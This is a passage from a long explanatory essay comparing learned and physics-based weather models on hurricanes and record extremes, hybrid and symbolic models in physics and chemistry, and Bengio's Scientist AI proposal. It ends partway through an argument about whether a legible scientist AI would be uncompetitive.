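A physical forecasting model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state, made by combining observations with a recent forecast. It then solves the flow equations on a grid in steps of a few minutes, with closures for clouds and eddies. The best-known example is HRES, the European Centre's high-resolution forecast, which has 137 layers and cells about 9 kilometres wide. The Centre also runs its model 50 times from slightly different starting states to produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts whose spread shows how uncertain the forecast is.

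Learned models such as GraphCast replace the equations with a network $f_\theta$ that jumps ahead by a much longer step:

$$\mathbf{x}(t+\Delta t) = f_\theta(\mathbf{x}(t)).$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the state of the whole atmosphere, $\theta$ is the network's parameters and $\Delta t$ is usually 6 to 24 hours. The networks still depend on physics indirectly. Most train on ERA5, a record of past weather that a physical model helped to produce, and most start each forecast from a state that a physical model helped to estimate.

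The networks can forecast accurately without behaving like the physics. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a network to step backwards in time. It estimated past weather with useful accuracy for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for a forecasting version. Physical equations can't do this because friction and mixing smooth out small differences as time runs forwards, so running the equations backwards magnifies every small error until the calculation fails. The networks also lacked the butterfly effect, in which even the tiniest errors in the starting state grow very quickly and spread from small scales to large ones.

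Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute both oddities to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They tested this on the four published versions of Pangu-Weather, which use time steps of different lengths. With 24-hour steps, forecasts were useful for 9.3 days. With one-hour steps, small errors grew more as they do in a physical model, but forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. They conclude that networks learn how small motions affect large ones without simulating the small ones, and so avoid the rapidly growing errors that simulating them would introduce.

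A network of this kind resembles an effective theory that nobody can read. This resemblance is also a reason to worry about unusual weather, because small motions may not have the same average effect in unprecedented conditions as they had in past weather.

### Hurricane forecasts in 2025 and 2026

The US National Hurricane Center first used AI models in its real-time work in 2025. Human forecasters consult many models to produce its official forecasts, and few single models beat those forecasts. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found in the Center's *Forecast Verification Report* that Google DeepMind's model predicted the tracks of Atlantic storms slightly better than the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific, it did especially well from 48 to 120 hours ahead. The official forecasts were unusually good in 2025, with average Atlantic track errors of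 37 kilometres at 12 hours and 300 kilometres at five days.

DeepMind's lead grew in 2026. Up to 6 September, its five-day storm track errors were as much as 30% lower than the Hurricane Center's, according to *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026). In October, Hurricane Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model predicted a landfall in that part of Florida from the start, while conventional models at first pointed to southeastern Louisiana.

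AI models have been less impressive at predicting storm intensity. By September 2026, DeepMind's model was only about level with the official intensity forecast, and a weighted combination of several models did better than either. The European Centre's own AI model predicted tracks very well in 2025, but Lowry reports that its intensity forecasts were worse than a simple estimate based on past storms. In August 2026 the Centre introduced a correction that cut the intensity error to a third of its previous size when tested on the 2025 storms.

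Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found the same contrast when they compared ensembles. For 41 storms in 2025, they measured how much probability each ensemble gave to the places where the storm went. FGN, a Google DeepMind network, did better than the European Centre's physical ensemble on about 90% of the storms. But the strongest winds FGN forecast were too weak at short and medium range, while the physical ensemble's were within 10% of the reference data.

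Storm tracks are a fairly easy test of extrapolation because a hurricane mostly goes where the large-scale winds carry it, and those winds are common in the training data even when the hurricane is exceptional. Unusual tracks are harder to predict. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted tracks better than physical models overall but did worse than they did on storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

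### The dispute over record weather

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third network, FuXi, against HRES in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They counted a value as a record if it was more extreme than any ERA5 value for the same place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020 alone, although a single heatwave can account for many heat records.

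GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES over the whole year, and all three networks did better on wind. For record-breaking weather, however, HRES had lower errors than every network at almost all forecast lengths, and its lead was largest for forecasts a few days ahead. The networks' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as they would if something held the predictions near the old record. A heatwave 5 degrees above the record would then produce an error of about 5 degrees. HRES's errors grew much less with the margin.

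Judging forecasts only on days when a record occurred has a serious flaw, which statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose that tomorrow's temperature will be 40 °C with a probability of 10% and 30 °C otherwise. One forecaster always predicts the average, 31 °C, and another always predicts 40 °C:

| Forecast | Average squared error, all days | Squared error, hot days only |
|---|---|---|
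| Always 31 °C | 9 | 81 |
| Always 40 °C | 90 | 0 |

The second forecaster is useless but looks perfect when judged only on the hot days, because nobody counts the false alarms. A forecaster whose reputation depends on such a test would do best to predict a disaster every day.

Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem, so they reported errors for all days as well and compared how many records each model correctly predicted at the same rate of false alarms. They also selected cases in which both HRES and GraphCast had predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES did better on records in each of these comparisons.

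Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that the comparison with HRES is unfair for another reason. Networks such as GraphCast keep squared error low by predicting roughly the average of the likely outcomes when a forecast is uncertain. HRES gives one possible course of the weather, which may include an extreme. In the example above, a network that predicts 31 °C may have learned exactly how likely 40 °C is, but its single-number forecast doesn't include that probability.

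They therefore compared ensembles, which can. They tested two Google DeepMind models, WeatherNext 2 (also called FGN) and WeatherGen, against the European Centre's physical ensemble on 2022 land temperatures. The table shows the share of record temperatures that were hotter than every forecast in the ensemble, for forecasts made half a day to five days ahead.

| Ensemble | Heat records above every member |
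|---|---|
| Physical | 39–45% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% |
| Physical, with statistical correction | 9–16% |

During the heatwave of July 2022, the temperature in London was higher than every forecast in the physical ensemble, even those made only 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures close to the one observed.

The last row of the table matters for readable models because its correction is a short formula. The formula shifts and rescales the physical ensemble's average, adds a seasonal adjustment, and widens or narrows the spread. Wessel and colleagues fitted its six constants separately for each place and forecast length. With this correction, the physical ensemble missed no more records than the networks did.

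However, the corrected ensemble caught so many records partly because it predicted too many. Records occurred only 72% as often as it forecast, compared with 97% for WeatherNext 2. The Brier score penalises both missed records and false alarms. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score for records was 24% better than the uncorrected physical ensemble's, WeatherGen's was 21% better and the corrected ensemble's was 14% better. Correcting the physical model therefore closed more than half of the gap to the best network.

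The result also depends on what counts as the true temperature. Wessel and colleagues mainly scored the forecasts against the starting states of HRES, which contain 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5 contains 622,799, and only 317,268 appear in both. Against ERA5, the networks lost much of their advantage, and the physical ensemble had the better Brier score for records at some times of day. The networks again did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but by less than in the main test. Between 50% and 52% of the station records were above every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physical ensemble.

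The study covered only heat in one year, so it doesn't overturn what Zhang and colleagues found for cold and wind. Zhang's team is now testing probabilistic networks too, according to Physics World.

### Misses and false alarms

Zhang also helped to write a paper that explains much of the disagreement. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, scored the same forecasts for 2022 in several ways. They compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, a network from Microsoft. Their results imply these numbers for every 100 heat records that occurred:

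| Model | Records caught | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES caught the most records but also gave by far the most false alarms. It was generally best for heat, cold and wind on a score that covers only the days when records occurred, which leaves out false alarms. At longer range, it was considerably worse than all three networks on another score, which counts false alarms and can weigh them three times as heavily as misses.

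Which model is more useful depends on how much harm misses and false alarms do. HRES had 26 fewer misses than Aurora but 88 more false alarms. A city should therefore prefer HRES if it loses more than about 3.4 times as much from an unexpected heatwave as from an unnecessary warning, and Aurora if it loses less than that.

A city could also issue warnings when Aurora's forecast fell just short of the record, which would catch more records but cause more false alarms. To allow for such adjustments, Biegert and colleagues converted each model's forecasts into the probabilities that best fitted the outcomes, then scored those. HRES and the better networks then scored much closer together, and neither approach was consistently ahead. Most of the disagreement between scores came from how often the models predicted records rather than how much information their forecasts contained.

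Biegert, Allen and colleagues applied the same kind of conversion to forecasts for 2020, one of the years Zhang and colleagues tested, in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026). GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, even for record-level events. This method measures how informative a forecast could be after an ideal correction, which is chosen using the actual outcomes. A forecaster has to choose the correction in advance, which is hard for records because they are rare.

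### Whether the records were new to the networks

A record tests extrapolation only if the network has never trained on anything like it. All of these studies defined records relative to the years 1979 to 2017, but several of the networks had trained on later years.

Pangu-Weather and FuXi were trained only on data up to 2017, so the records in Zhang and colleagues' tests were outside their training data. The same was true of the 2018 records used to test GraphCast. But the version of GraphCast tested on 2020 was also trained on data from 2018 and 2019, and some of the 2020 records may have been no hotter than weather in those two years.

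The operational version of GraphCast had trained on data from 2016 to 2021, but HRES still beat it on record weather from 2020. Because GraphCast had trained on that year, a failure to extrapolate can't explain all of its weakness. Another likely cause is that it was trained to predict averages, as Wessel and colleagues argue.

None of the networks in Biegert and colleagues' comparison had trained on 2022, but GraphCast and Aurora had trained on some data from after 2017. WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen had extra training on the European Centre's recent operational data, which almost certainly go beyond 2017. The networks' success with record heat is therefore good evidence that they can forecast it, but weaker evidence that they can extrapolate. Wessel and colleagues say that their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation.

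Even a true local record may resemble weather from elsewhere in a network's training data. A temperature of 40 °C was unprecedented in London in July 2022 but ordinary in southern Spain, and a network applies what it has learned in one place to others. To test whether it can predict weather unlike any it has trained on, researchers have to control the training data.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

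Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained FourCastNet, an early weather network, on data that left out every moment when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This excluded nearly all hurricanes and typhoons of Categories 3 to 5, since stronger storms have lower pressure at their centres. They then tested the network on 20 Category 5 storms, whose pressure falls below 970 hectopascals in the ERA5 dataset.

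The retrained network predicted that the storms' central pressure would hardly fall below 980 hPa. If a storm was already stronger than any in the training data when a forecast began, the network predicted that the storm would weaken. None of its forecasts for Hurricane Lee in 2023 predicted the growth to Category 5. Another version was trained with the same amount of data removed at random, but with all the strong storms kept. It predicted the 20 storms fairly well, so the smaller training set did not cause the errors.

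The problem did not show up in ordinary accuracy scores. The network trained without strong storms was as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker storms and the tracks of the Category 5 storms.

The network could, however, apply what it learned in one region to another. When Sun and colleagues removed strong tropical cyclones from the training data for only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, the network predicted Category 5 storms in that region much better than a version trained without strong tropical cyclones from any region, though usually worse than one trained on the full data. Strong winter storms outside the tropics didn't help, even though their pressure was just as low. Those storms get their energy differently, and their winds and pressure have a different relationship.

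The researchers also checked a short law that links wind and pressure in a tropical storm. At a distance $r$ from the centre,

$$g\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV,$$

where $V$ is the speed of the wind around the centre, $Z$ is the height of a surface of constant pressure, $g$ is the strength of gravity and $f$ represents the effect of the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push from the pressure difference, and the right side is what is needed to keep the air circling. The storms in ERA5 obey this law closely. FourCastNet's forecasts broke it within about 200 kilometres of the centre, even when the network had trained on all the data.

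A physical model has no built-in limit at the strongest storm on record, because it solves the same equations for weak and strong storms. Its closures are less certain to hold for stronger storms, since people have tuned them to past weather. FourCastNet is an old design, so the experiment is weak evidence of how newer networks would perform if strong storms were left out of their training data. But newer networks have the same basic difficulty, because they are trained on the same few decades of weather.

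### Controlled tests of formulas and networks

HRES is a huge simulation, not a short law, so the weather results can't show whether brevity itself helps with extrapolation. The closest evidence from the other fields doesn't separate brevity from other differences. The cloud-cover formula beat networks on new data only when there was very little data for retuning, and the learned potentials that made materials too soft were not compared with short formulas fitted to the same data. A few experiments have isolated the effect of brevity better.

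In *Extrapolation and Learning Equations* (2016), Georg Martius and Christoph Lampert built a network that a person can write down as a formula after training. Its units calculate sines, cosines and products as well as the usual sums, and the training pushes most of the connections to zero, which leaves fewer terms to write. They trained it on the motion of a pendulum and compared it with an ordinary network. Within the range of the training data, both had errors of about 0.01. Far outside that range, the formula network's error was about 0.02 and the ordinary network's was about 0.36.

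The equations for a pendulum contain a sine, which the formula network could represent. Martius and Lampert also tried a pendulum hanging from a moving cart, whose equations contain a division. Their network had no unit for dividing, so it fitted the training data with another formula. The fit was good, but the formula extrapolated poorly, as $x - x^3/6$ does. Martius and Lampert added division in a later version, with Subham Sahoo.

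In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), Miles Cranmer and colleagues compared a formula with the neural network it came from. They used data from a simulation of dark matter, the invisible matter that makes up most of the mass in the universe. The network was trained to predict how dense the matter is around each clump from the masses and positions of nearby clumps. The researchers then used symbolic regression to replace the parts of the network with short expressions. The resulting formula adds up a contribution from each neighbour, which grows with the neighbour's mass and shrinks with its distance.

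To test extrapolation, they left the densest fifth of the clumps out of the training data:

| Average error | Training data | Densest clumps |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

On the kind of data both had trained on, the formula was less accurate than the network by 0.018, but on the densest clumps it was more accurate by 0.053. Nobody had known the formula beforehand, so this result supports short laws more strongly than the pendulum does. However, it comes from one formula and one network on simulated data, and a different network might have extrapolated better.

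In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of planets in millions of simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' later positions very accurately. To see what it had learned, they trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, then used symbolic regression to find a formula that fit its predictions. The formula was not Newton's law, and different samples of solar systems gave different formulas.

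This experiment tested whether the network could answer a new kind of question, not whether its orbit predictions failed outside the training range. The network might also contain something like Newton's law in a form that a little extra training doesn't bring out. Still, a model can easily predict orbits without representing force, because a single planet follows an ellipse around its star and the model only has to work out that ellipse and continue it. If the star suddenly lost more than half its mass, Newton's law implies that a planet on a circular orbit would escape, but a model that only continued ellipses would predict that it stayed in orbit.

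## Hybrid models that join equations and neural networks

Laws such as Newton's can work far outside the data they were tested on, but they include only what someone has written into them. Hybrid models use written equations for part of a prediction and learned networks for the rest, in the hope of combining a network's accuracy with a law's legibility. The hybrids below come in four designs. Several match or beat older equations, but each still has a part that people can't read.

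### Known equations with a learned correction

The simplest hybrid adds a learned correction $r$ to a known equation $f$:

$$y = f(x) + r(x).$$

NeuralGCM, which Google researchers published in 2024, is a hybrid model of the atmosphere. *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (2024) describes its two parts. One solves the equations for large-scale air flow on a grid, and the other is a neural network that replaces the usual closures for clouds, rain and small eddies. At each step, the model adds the two contributions and moves the weather forward.

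The network learns from the difference between the equations' output and ERA5, the record of past weather, over forecasts of six hours to five days, according to *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025). The developers wrote the equation solver so that a computer can calculate how a small change in any of the network's parameters would alter the forecast days later. Training can therefore correct errors that appear only after many steps, which is impossible for a closure trained on stored data. This design also let the developers train a later version directly on satellite measurements of rain.

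Google reported in 2024 that NeuralGCM's ensemble was more accurate than the European Centre's physical ensemble about 95% of the time, for forecasts two to 15 days ahead. The model also needs little computing power, partly because its grid can be very coarse. *Subseasonal Predictability and Atmospheric Dynamics of the 2025 Los Angeles Wildfires* (2026) used a version with cells about 310 kilometres wide to run 1,000 simulations of the two months around the fires, while the European Centre's ensemble has 50 members. The researchers supplied the sea temperatures that later occurred, so these were not true forecasts. *Advancing Seasonal Prediction of Tropical Cyclone Activity* (Zhang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used NeuralGCM to predict whole storm seasons.

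A physicist can read NeuralGCM's flow equations but not its rules for clouds and rain. The network probably also corrects errors that come from the coarse grid, since it learns from everything the equations get wrong. The readable equations do not always help with new conditions. NeuralGCM has no input for greenhouse gases, so nobody can use it to calculate how doubling carbon dioxide would directly affect the air. That effect comes from how the air absorbs heat, one of the processes the network replaced. Long runs also need some help from outside the model. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) held the planet's average surface pressure fixed to keep the simulation stable.

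### How much of a prediction is readable

Anyone who calls a hybrid legible should say how much of its accuracy comes from the readable part. The natural measure is the share of variance each part explains. Here is an invented example, in which the quantity to predict has a variance of 100:

| Model (invented numbers) | Squared error | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Equation alone | 20 | 80% |
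| Network alone | 10 | 90% |
| Equation plus learned correction | 5 | 95% |

The equation, which is the readable part of the hybrid, explains 80 of its 95 percentage points, or 84%. The network alone explains 90 points, and adding the equation to it contributes only 5. Both figures for the equation's contribution are correct. They differ because the equation and the network mostly explain the same variation, which is attributed to whichever is counted first. A fair report would give both figures.

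An equation can also look more accurate when it is scored on a variable's value than on its change. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that temperature has a variance of 100 and that the square of its change over six hours averages 4. A forecaster who repeats the current temperature then explains 96% of the variance. An equation that halves the remaining squared error explains 98%, but it accounts for only half of the squared change. For a model that moves forward in short steps, the share of the change explained is more informative.

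### A learned term inside an exact theory

In density functional theory (DFT), only one term has an unknown exact form, so the gap for a neural network to fill is precisely defined. That term is the exchange-correlation energy, which covers the quantum effects of electrons on each other. Researchers have spent more than 60 years writing approximate formulas for it, and there are now hundreds.

Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, replaced these formulas with a network called Skala, built at Microsoft. Microsoft announced the current version, Skala 1.1, in August in *Broadening access to Skala creates a faster path to predictive DFT* (2026). Skala calculates the missing energy as

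$$E_{xc} = -\frac{3}{4}\left(\frac{6}{\pi}\right)^{1/3}\int \left(\rho_\uparrow^{4/3} + \rho_\downarrow^{4/3}\right) f_\theta \, dr,$$

where $\rho_\uparrow$ and $\rho_\downarrow$ are the densities of electrons with each of the two spins, and $f_\theta$ is the network's output at each point in space. If $f_\theta$ were 1 everywhere, this would be the textbook formula for the exchange energy of a uniform gas of electrons. The network therefore only adjusts a known formula up or down. Its output also has a fixed upper limit, which guarantees that the energy obeys a lower bound that mathematicians have proved.

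Skala has 385,217 parameters, and its developers trained it on about 400,000 energy differences from much more expensive quantum calculations. They tested it on GMTKN55, a standard collection of 55 sets of chemical problems, after removing molecules that matched the test molecules from the training data (except those with one or two atoms). Errors are weighted averages in kilocalories per mole:

| Method | Error | Growth in computing time with size $N$ |
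|---|---|---|
| B97M-V (formula) | 5.56 | $N^3$ |
| ωB97M-V (formula) | 3.23 | $N^4$ |
| Skala 1.1 (network) | 2.80 | $N^3$ |

This is one of the better measurements of how much accuracy a legible formula loses, although the developers of the formulas fitted them to other data. The loss is only 0.43 for the best formula in the comparison, but 2.76 for a formula whose computing time grows at the same rate as Skala's. Chemists who want a readable term can recover most of the accuracy by using more computer time, but doubling the size of a molecule then multiplies the computing time by about 16 instead of eight.

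Much of Skala's accuracy comes from a small part of the network that passes information between distant points. Without it, the average error roughly doubled. A chemist can plot $f_\theta$ for a given molecule and see where it differs from the old formula, but cannot predict what it will be for the next molecule.

Skala also learned some physics that nobody had built in. Electrons move faster as they avoid each other, so one component of the energy must always be positive. A version trained only on the energies needed to break molecules into atoms mostly violated this rule, but the version trained on all the data satisfied it for every atom in the test.

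### Formulas fitted to parts of a network

A third design, symbolic distillation, starts with an ordinary network and replaces parts of it with formulas after training. This method produced the dark-matter formula that extrapolated better than the network it came from. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) turned the method into a general tool. The program records the inputs and outputs of one part of a trained network, then uses symbolic regression to find formulas that match them. The user replaces that part with one of the formulas and can then continue training the rest of the network.

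Training a network first makes the search for formulas much easier. Suppose the force on a particle is a sum of contributions from its neighbours, followed by a further calculation. A direct search has to find both formulas at once, so with 1,000 candidates for each there are a million combinations. If separate parts of a network have learned the two steps, the search can fit them one at a time, with only 2,000 candidates in total. Tan and colleagues recovered the correct force law this way in all four of their simulated systems, including springs and electric charges, while symbolic regression on the raw data failed.

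They also tested the method on the Lorenz system, three short equations whose solutions are chaotic. They hid its three variables inside a larger set of mixed measurements and trained a network on a single trajectory. The network was more accurate than the formulas fitted to it on that trajectory, but the formulas had much lower errors on average over 200 new ones. The formulas again extrapolated better, although a network trained on one trajectory is a weak baseline. They were also not Lorenz's equations, because the network had learned its own three variables, each a blend of the originals, so a reader can follow every term without knowing what the variables mean.

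Fitting a formula to part of a network fails most often when that part has many inputs, because the number of possible formulas grows very quickly with the number of inputs. In a small language model, Tan and colleagues had to compress each block they replaced to 32 inputs and 8 outputs. Replacing four of the 28 blocks raised the model's prediction loss by roughly 10%, and most of that increase came from the compression rather than the formulas. Fitting also fails when a network spreads one relationship over several parts, because no single part then contains anything worth writing down. The force laws could be recovered cleanly because the network's designers knew beforehand that the forces act between pairs of particles and restricted one part of the network to handling those pairs.

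Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic-KAN*, avoid the separate fitting step. During training, each unit of their network gradually settles on one function from a list, such as a sine or a square, so the finished network is itself a formula. They warn that stacking many simple functions can produce an expression as opaque as an ordinary network, and that their method does not fully solve extrapolation. Cranmer told Quanta Magazine, in *The Physicist Working to Build Science-Literate AI* (2025), that symbolic methods tend to predict better outside the training data but take an enormous amount of computing.

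### AI systems that write mechanistic models

In the fourth design, a language model writes a simulation as ordinary code, with named parts and rates, and a computer tests it against data. The finished model contains no neural network. Jakob Macke, Daniel Gedon and Stefan Wahl set out a three-step programme for constraining, building and interpreting such models in Anthropic's *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (November 2026).

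Their method for the building step appears in Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*. It keeps a population of candidate programs. In each round, the computer scores every program by how probable it makes the real data, drops weak candidates and copies strong ones. A language model then rewrites a random selection of the survivors, using their scores and a written assessment of earlier versions, and the rest stay unchanged. The score for a program $m$ and an observation $x$ is

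$$p(x \mid m) = \int p(x \mid m, \theta)\, p(\theta)\, d\theta,$$

which averages over all plausible values of the program's parameters $\theta$ instead of using the best ones. A program that fits only at a few lucky settings therefore scores badly. This serves much the same purpose as description length, which charges for every extra parameter.

In one test, the researchers took a published model of how the kidneys regulate potassium and replaced its rule for the hormone aldosterone with a constant. The only data were measurements at five time points on each of four diets. In every run, the method favoured feedback rules very similar to the one they had removed. In another test, they used the method to look for additions that would make the Hodgkin-Huxley equations better match recordings from ten real neurons. In nine of ten runs, the top-ranked addition was the M current, a slow flow of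 potassium that makes a neuron fire less often during a long stimulus.

Both answers were already in the scientific literature, so the language model may have remembered them. Wahl and colleagues accept that they have not shown whether the method finds new mechanisms. Rewriting a single program repeatedly gave a slightly better fit than using a population of programs, both on the neurons (243 against 256, where lower is better) and on the kidney (37 against 43). The population's advantage is that it shows which alternatives are consistent with the data. Several programs combined the M current with a second channel, and it was not possible to tell from the recordings which second channel was right.

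The researchers left black-box predictors out of the comparison because they lack readable mechanisms, so nobody knows how much accuracy these programs give up. The programs can also run to hundreds of lines, so they aren't guaranteed to be legible. The Transmitter's *Models at the speed of thought* points out that slow coding used to push neuroscientists towards simple models that they could analyse. That pressure disappears when an AI system can write and test a complicated model quickly, and the resulting code may go unread even though it is readable.

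### Reading and teaching what a network has learned

Some researchers try to learn from a network without changing it, so it loses no accuracy. An essay in The Transmitter objects that AlphaFold offers nothing a person can reason from. Elana Simon and James Zou had some success interpreting a different protein network, the language model ESM-2. In 2024 they trained a second network to represent ESM-2's internal activity as a sum of a few features chosen from thousands. In a single layer, up to 2,548 of these features matched known biological concepts such as binding sites, covering up to 143 concepts. By comparison, at most 46 of ESM-2's individual neurons in a layer matched known concepts, covering 15 of them.

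A biologist can learn from this what the network detects, but not how it combines thousands of detections into a prediction. The matching also relied on a catalogue of concepts that biologists already had. A feature that stands for something new would match nothing in the catalogue, and a researcher would have to work out its meaning from the proteins that activate it.

The chess study with AlphaZero went after new ideas directly. Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues looked for a direction $v$ in the network's internal activity that separates good lines of play from slightly worse ones:

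$$v \cdot z_{\text{good}} > v \cdot z_{\text{worse}},$$

where $z$ is the list of numbers inside the network for a position. They kept an idea only if it was teachable. To check this, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the idea, and required it to choose the stronger version's moves more often in positions it had not trained on. All four grandmasters who then studied the ideas got better at chess puzzles, though with so few players, ordinary practice could account for some of the improvement. The check with the weaker network would carry over to science more easily than the puzzles, since it needs only a student whose predictions someone can score.

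### When the learned part hides errors in the equations

The main objection to adding a network to an equation is that the network can make up for almost any mistake in the equation, and the equation's constants then lose their meaning. For example, a spring that stiffens as it stretches might have a true force of $3x + 0.5x^3$. A researcher models it as $kx + r(x)$, where $r$ is a flexible network. If $k = 3$, the network has to learn $0.5x^3$, and if $k = 100$, it has to learn $-97x + 0.5x^3$. Both versions predict the force perfectly, so fitting the data doesn't determine $k$.

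In 2021, Yuan Yin, Vincent Le Guen and colleagues proposed choosing the smallest correction that still fits the data. This gives a unique value for the spring constant, but not necessarily the right one. If the measurements are spread evenly between $x = -1$ and $x = 1$, the average square of $r$ is smallest at $k = 3.3$, while the true value is 3. The estimate is too high because a straight line can fit part of the cubic term, and the method assigns that part to the equation. It would have found exactly 3 if the missing term had been $0.5x^2$, because the best-fitting line through the origin for that term has zero slope over the same range.

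A separate experiment is safer when possible. At $x = 0.1$ the cubic term makes up less than 0.2% of the force, so the researcher could measure $k$ with tiny stretches and then keep it fixed while training the network.

Another safeguard is to check a quantity that the training did not target. In DFT, a wrong energy formula applied to a wrong electron density can give the right energy if the two errors cancel. Luise and colleagues therefore tracked Skala's dipole moments, which depend on the electron density, while they trained it on energies. The energies and dipoles became more accurate together, and Skala's final dipole error was lower than that of any older formula they tested (4.43 against 5.18 for the next best). This is good evidence against cancelling errors, though slightly weaker than if they had checked the dipoles only once, at the end.

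Hand-written models have the same problem. According to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), new closures such as the cloud-cover equation improve a climate model as long as researchers retune them together with the existing ones. This is probably because people had tuned the old constants to compensate for errors in the old cloud rule. A constant in a readable equation, like a weight in a network, can therefore be set to offset errors elsewhere in the model, and the constant is easier to mistake for a fact.

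*Position*, a paper on AI-generated scientific hypotheses, extends the objection by arguing that many incompatible mechanisms usually fit complex observational data equally well. Neither accurate predictions nor a coherent explanation is therefore enough to show that a model has found the right mechanism. The neuron programs with different second channels are a small example. More recordings of the same kind might never distinguish them, but a drug that blocks one of the channels could, because the programs would then predict different firing.

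## Whether the accuracy gap makes a legible scientist AI uncompetitive

When several mechanisms fit the same data, a careful forecaster can keep all of them and weight each by the evidence for it. Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would do this for questions on any subject. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Whether the system could compete with black-box predictors depends largely on which part people have to be able to read.

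### Readable theories, unreadable answers

The world model gives each theory $T$ a weight that depends on its length and on how well it fits the data $D$:

$$P(T \mid D) \propto 2^{-L(T)} \times P(D \mid T).$$

Here $L(T)$ is the number of bits needed to state the theory, and $P(D \mid T)$ is how probable the theory makes the data. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a theory ten bits longer than another has to make the data 1,024 times more probable to have the same weight. This is the description-length rule in another form.

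The inference machine takes a weighted average of the theories' predictions. Suppose a theory with a weight of 70% gives a treatment a 10% chance of causing harm, and a theory with a weight of 30% gives it an 80% chance. The weighted average is $0.7 \times 10\% + 0.3 \times 80\% = 31\%$. There are far too many possible theories to compute this average exactly, so a neural network would learn to estimate it, partly by training on examples generated from the theories.

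Only the theories have to be readable. Bengio and colleagues expect these to describe causes and effects in mathematics or ordinary language, but write that the more precise answers "will generally remain uninterpretable". They compare this to Go, where the rules fit on a page of code but strong play takes a large network.

The theories don't have to be short equations either. A theory can include a complicated numerical formula or, as a last resort, the parameters of a trained predictor. The weighting penalises length, but with enough data it can still give a network more weight than an equation, as it would in the cloud-cover study. For large molecules, the system would rely on approximate chemical theories because it would not have enough computing power to work out the consequences of the quantum equations.

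LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal to build the system, has since changed the design. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, centre it on a neural network called the Predictor, which takes a statement in plain language and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the answer is 0.05. Before training, software would label each record in the data as either a fact, such as a measurement or a proven theorem, or a claim that someone made. The Predictor would then learn to judge whether claims are true rather than to repeat them.

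A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that could help answer a question. Suppose someone asks whether a new pill will lower a patient's blood pressure, and the Explainer proposes "the drug reaches the blood". The Predictor might give this statement a 60% probability, and the pill a 50% chance of working if the statement is true and 5% if it is false. The answer is then $0.6 \times 50\% + 0.4 \times 5\% = 32\%$. The system can average over several sets of statements and show them to the user. A doctor who knows the drug never reaches the blood can see that the answer should be 5%.

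The explanation is optional in the 2026 paper, since the Predictor can also answer directly. In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues are stricter. They say predictions "must flow through an interpretable structure", a causal model worded in natural language. But neither account requires human-readable parameters or short equations. LawZero expects the Predictor to learn some principles as simple as Newton's $f = ma$ and some much more complicated theories, for instance about how chemical compounds interact.

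### The argument that a legible system would lose

Someone who thinks that legibility would make a scientist AI uncompetitive could argue as follows:

1. Some valuable scientific fields have no compact law.
2. In those fields, legible theories predict less accurately than black boxes.
3. Buyers choose the most accurate predictor.
4. A scientist AI that has to state legible theories will therefore lose to opaque rivals.

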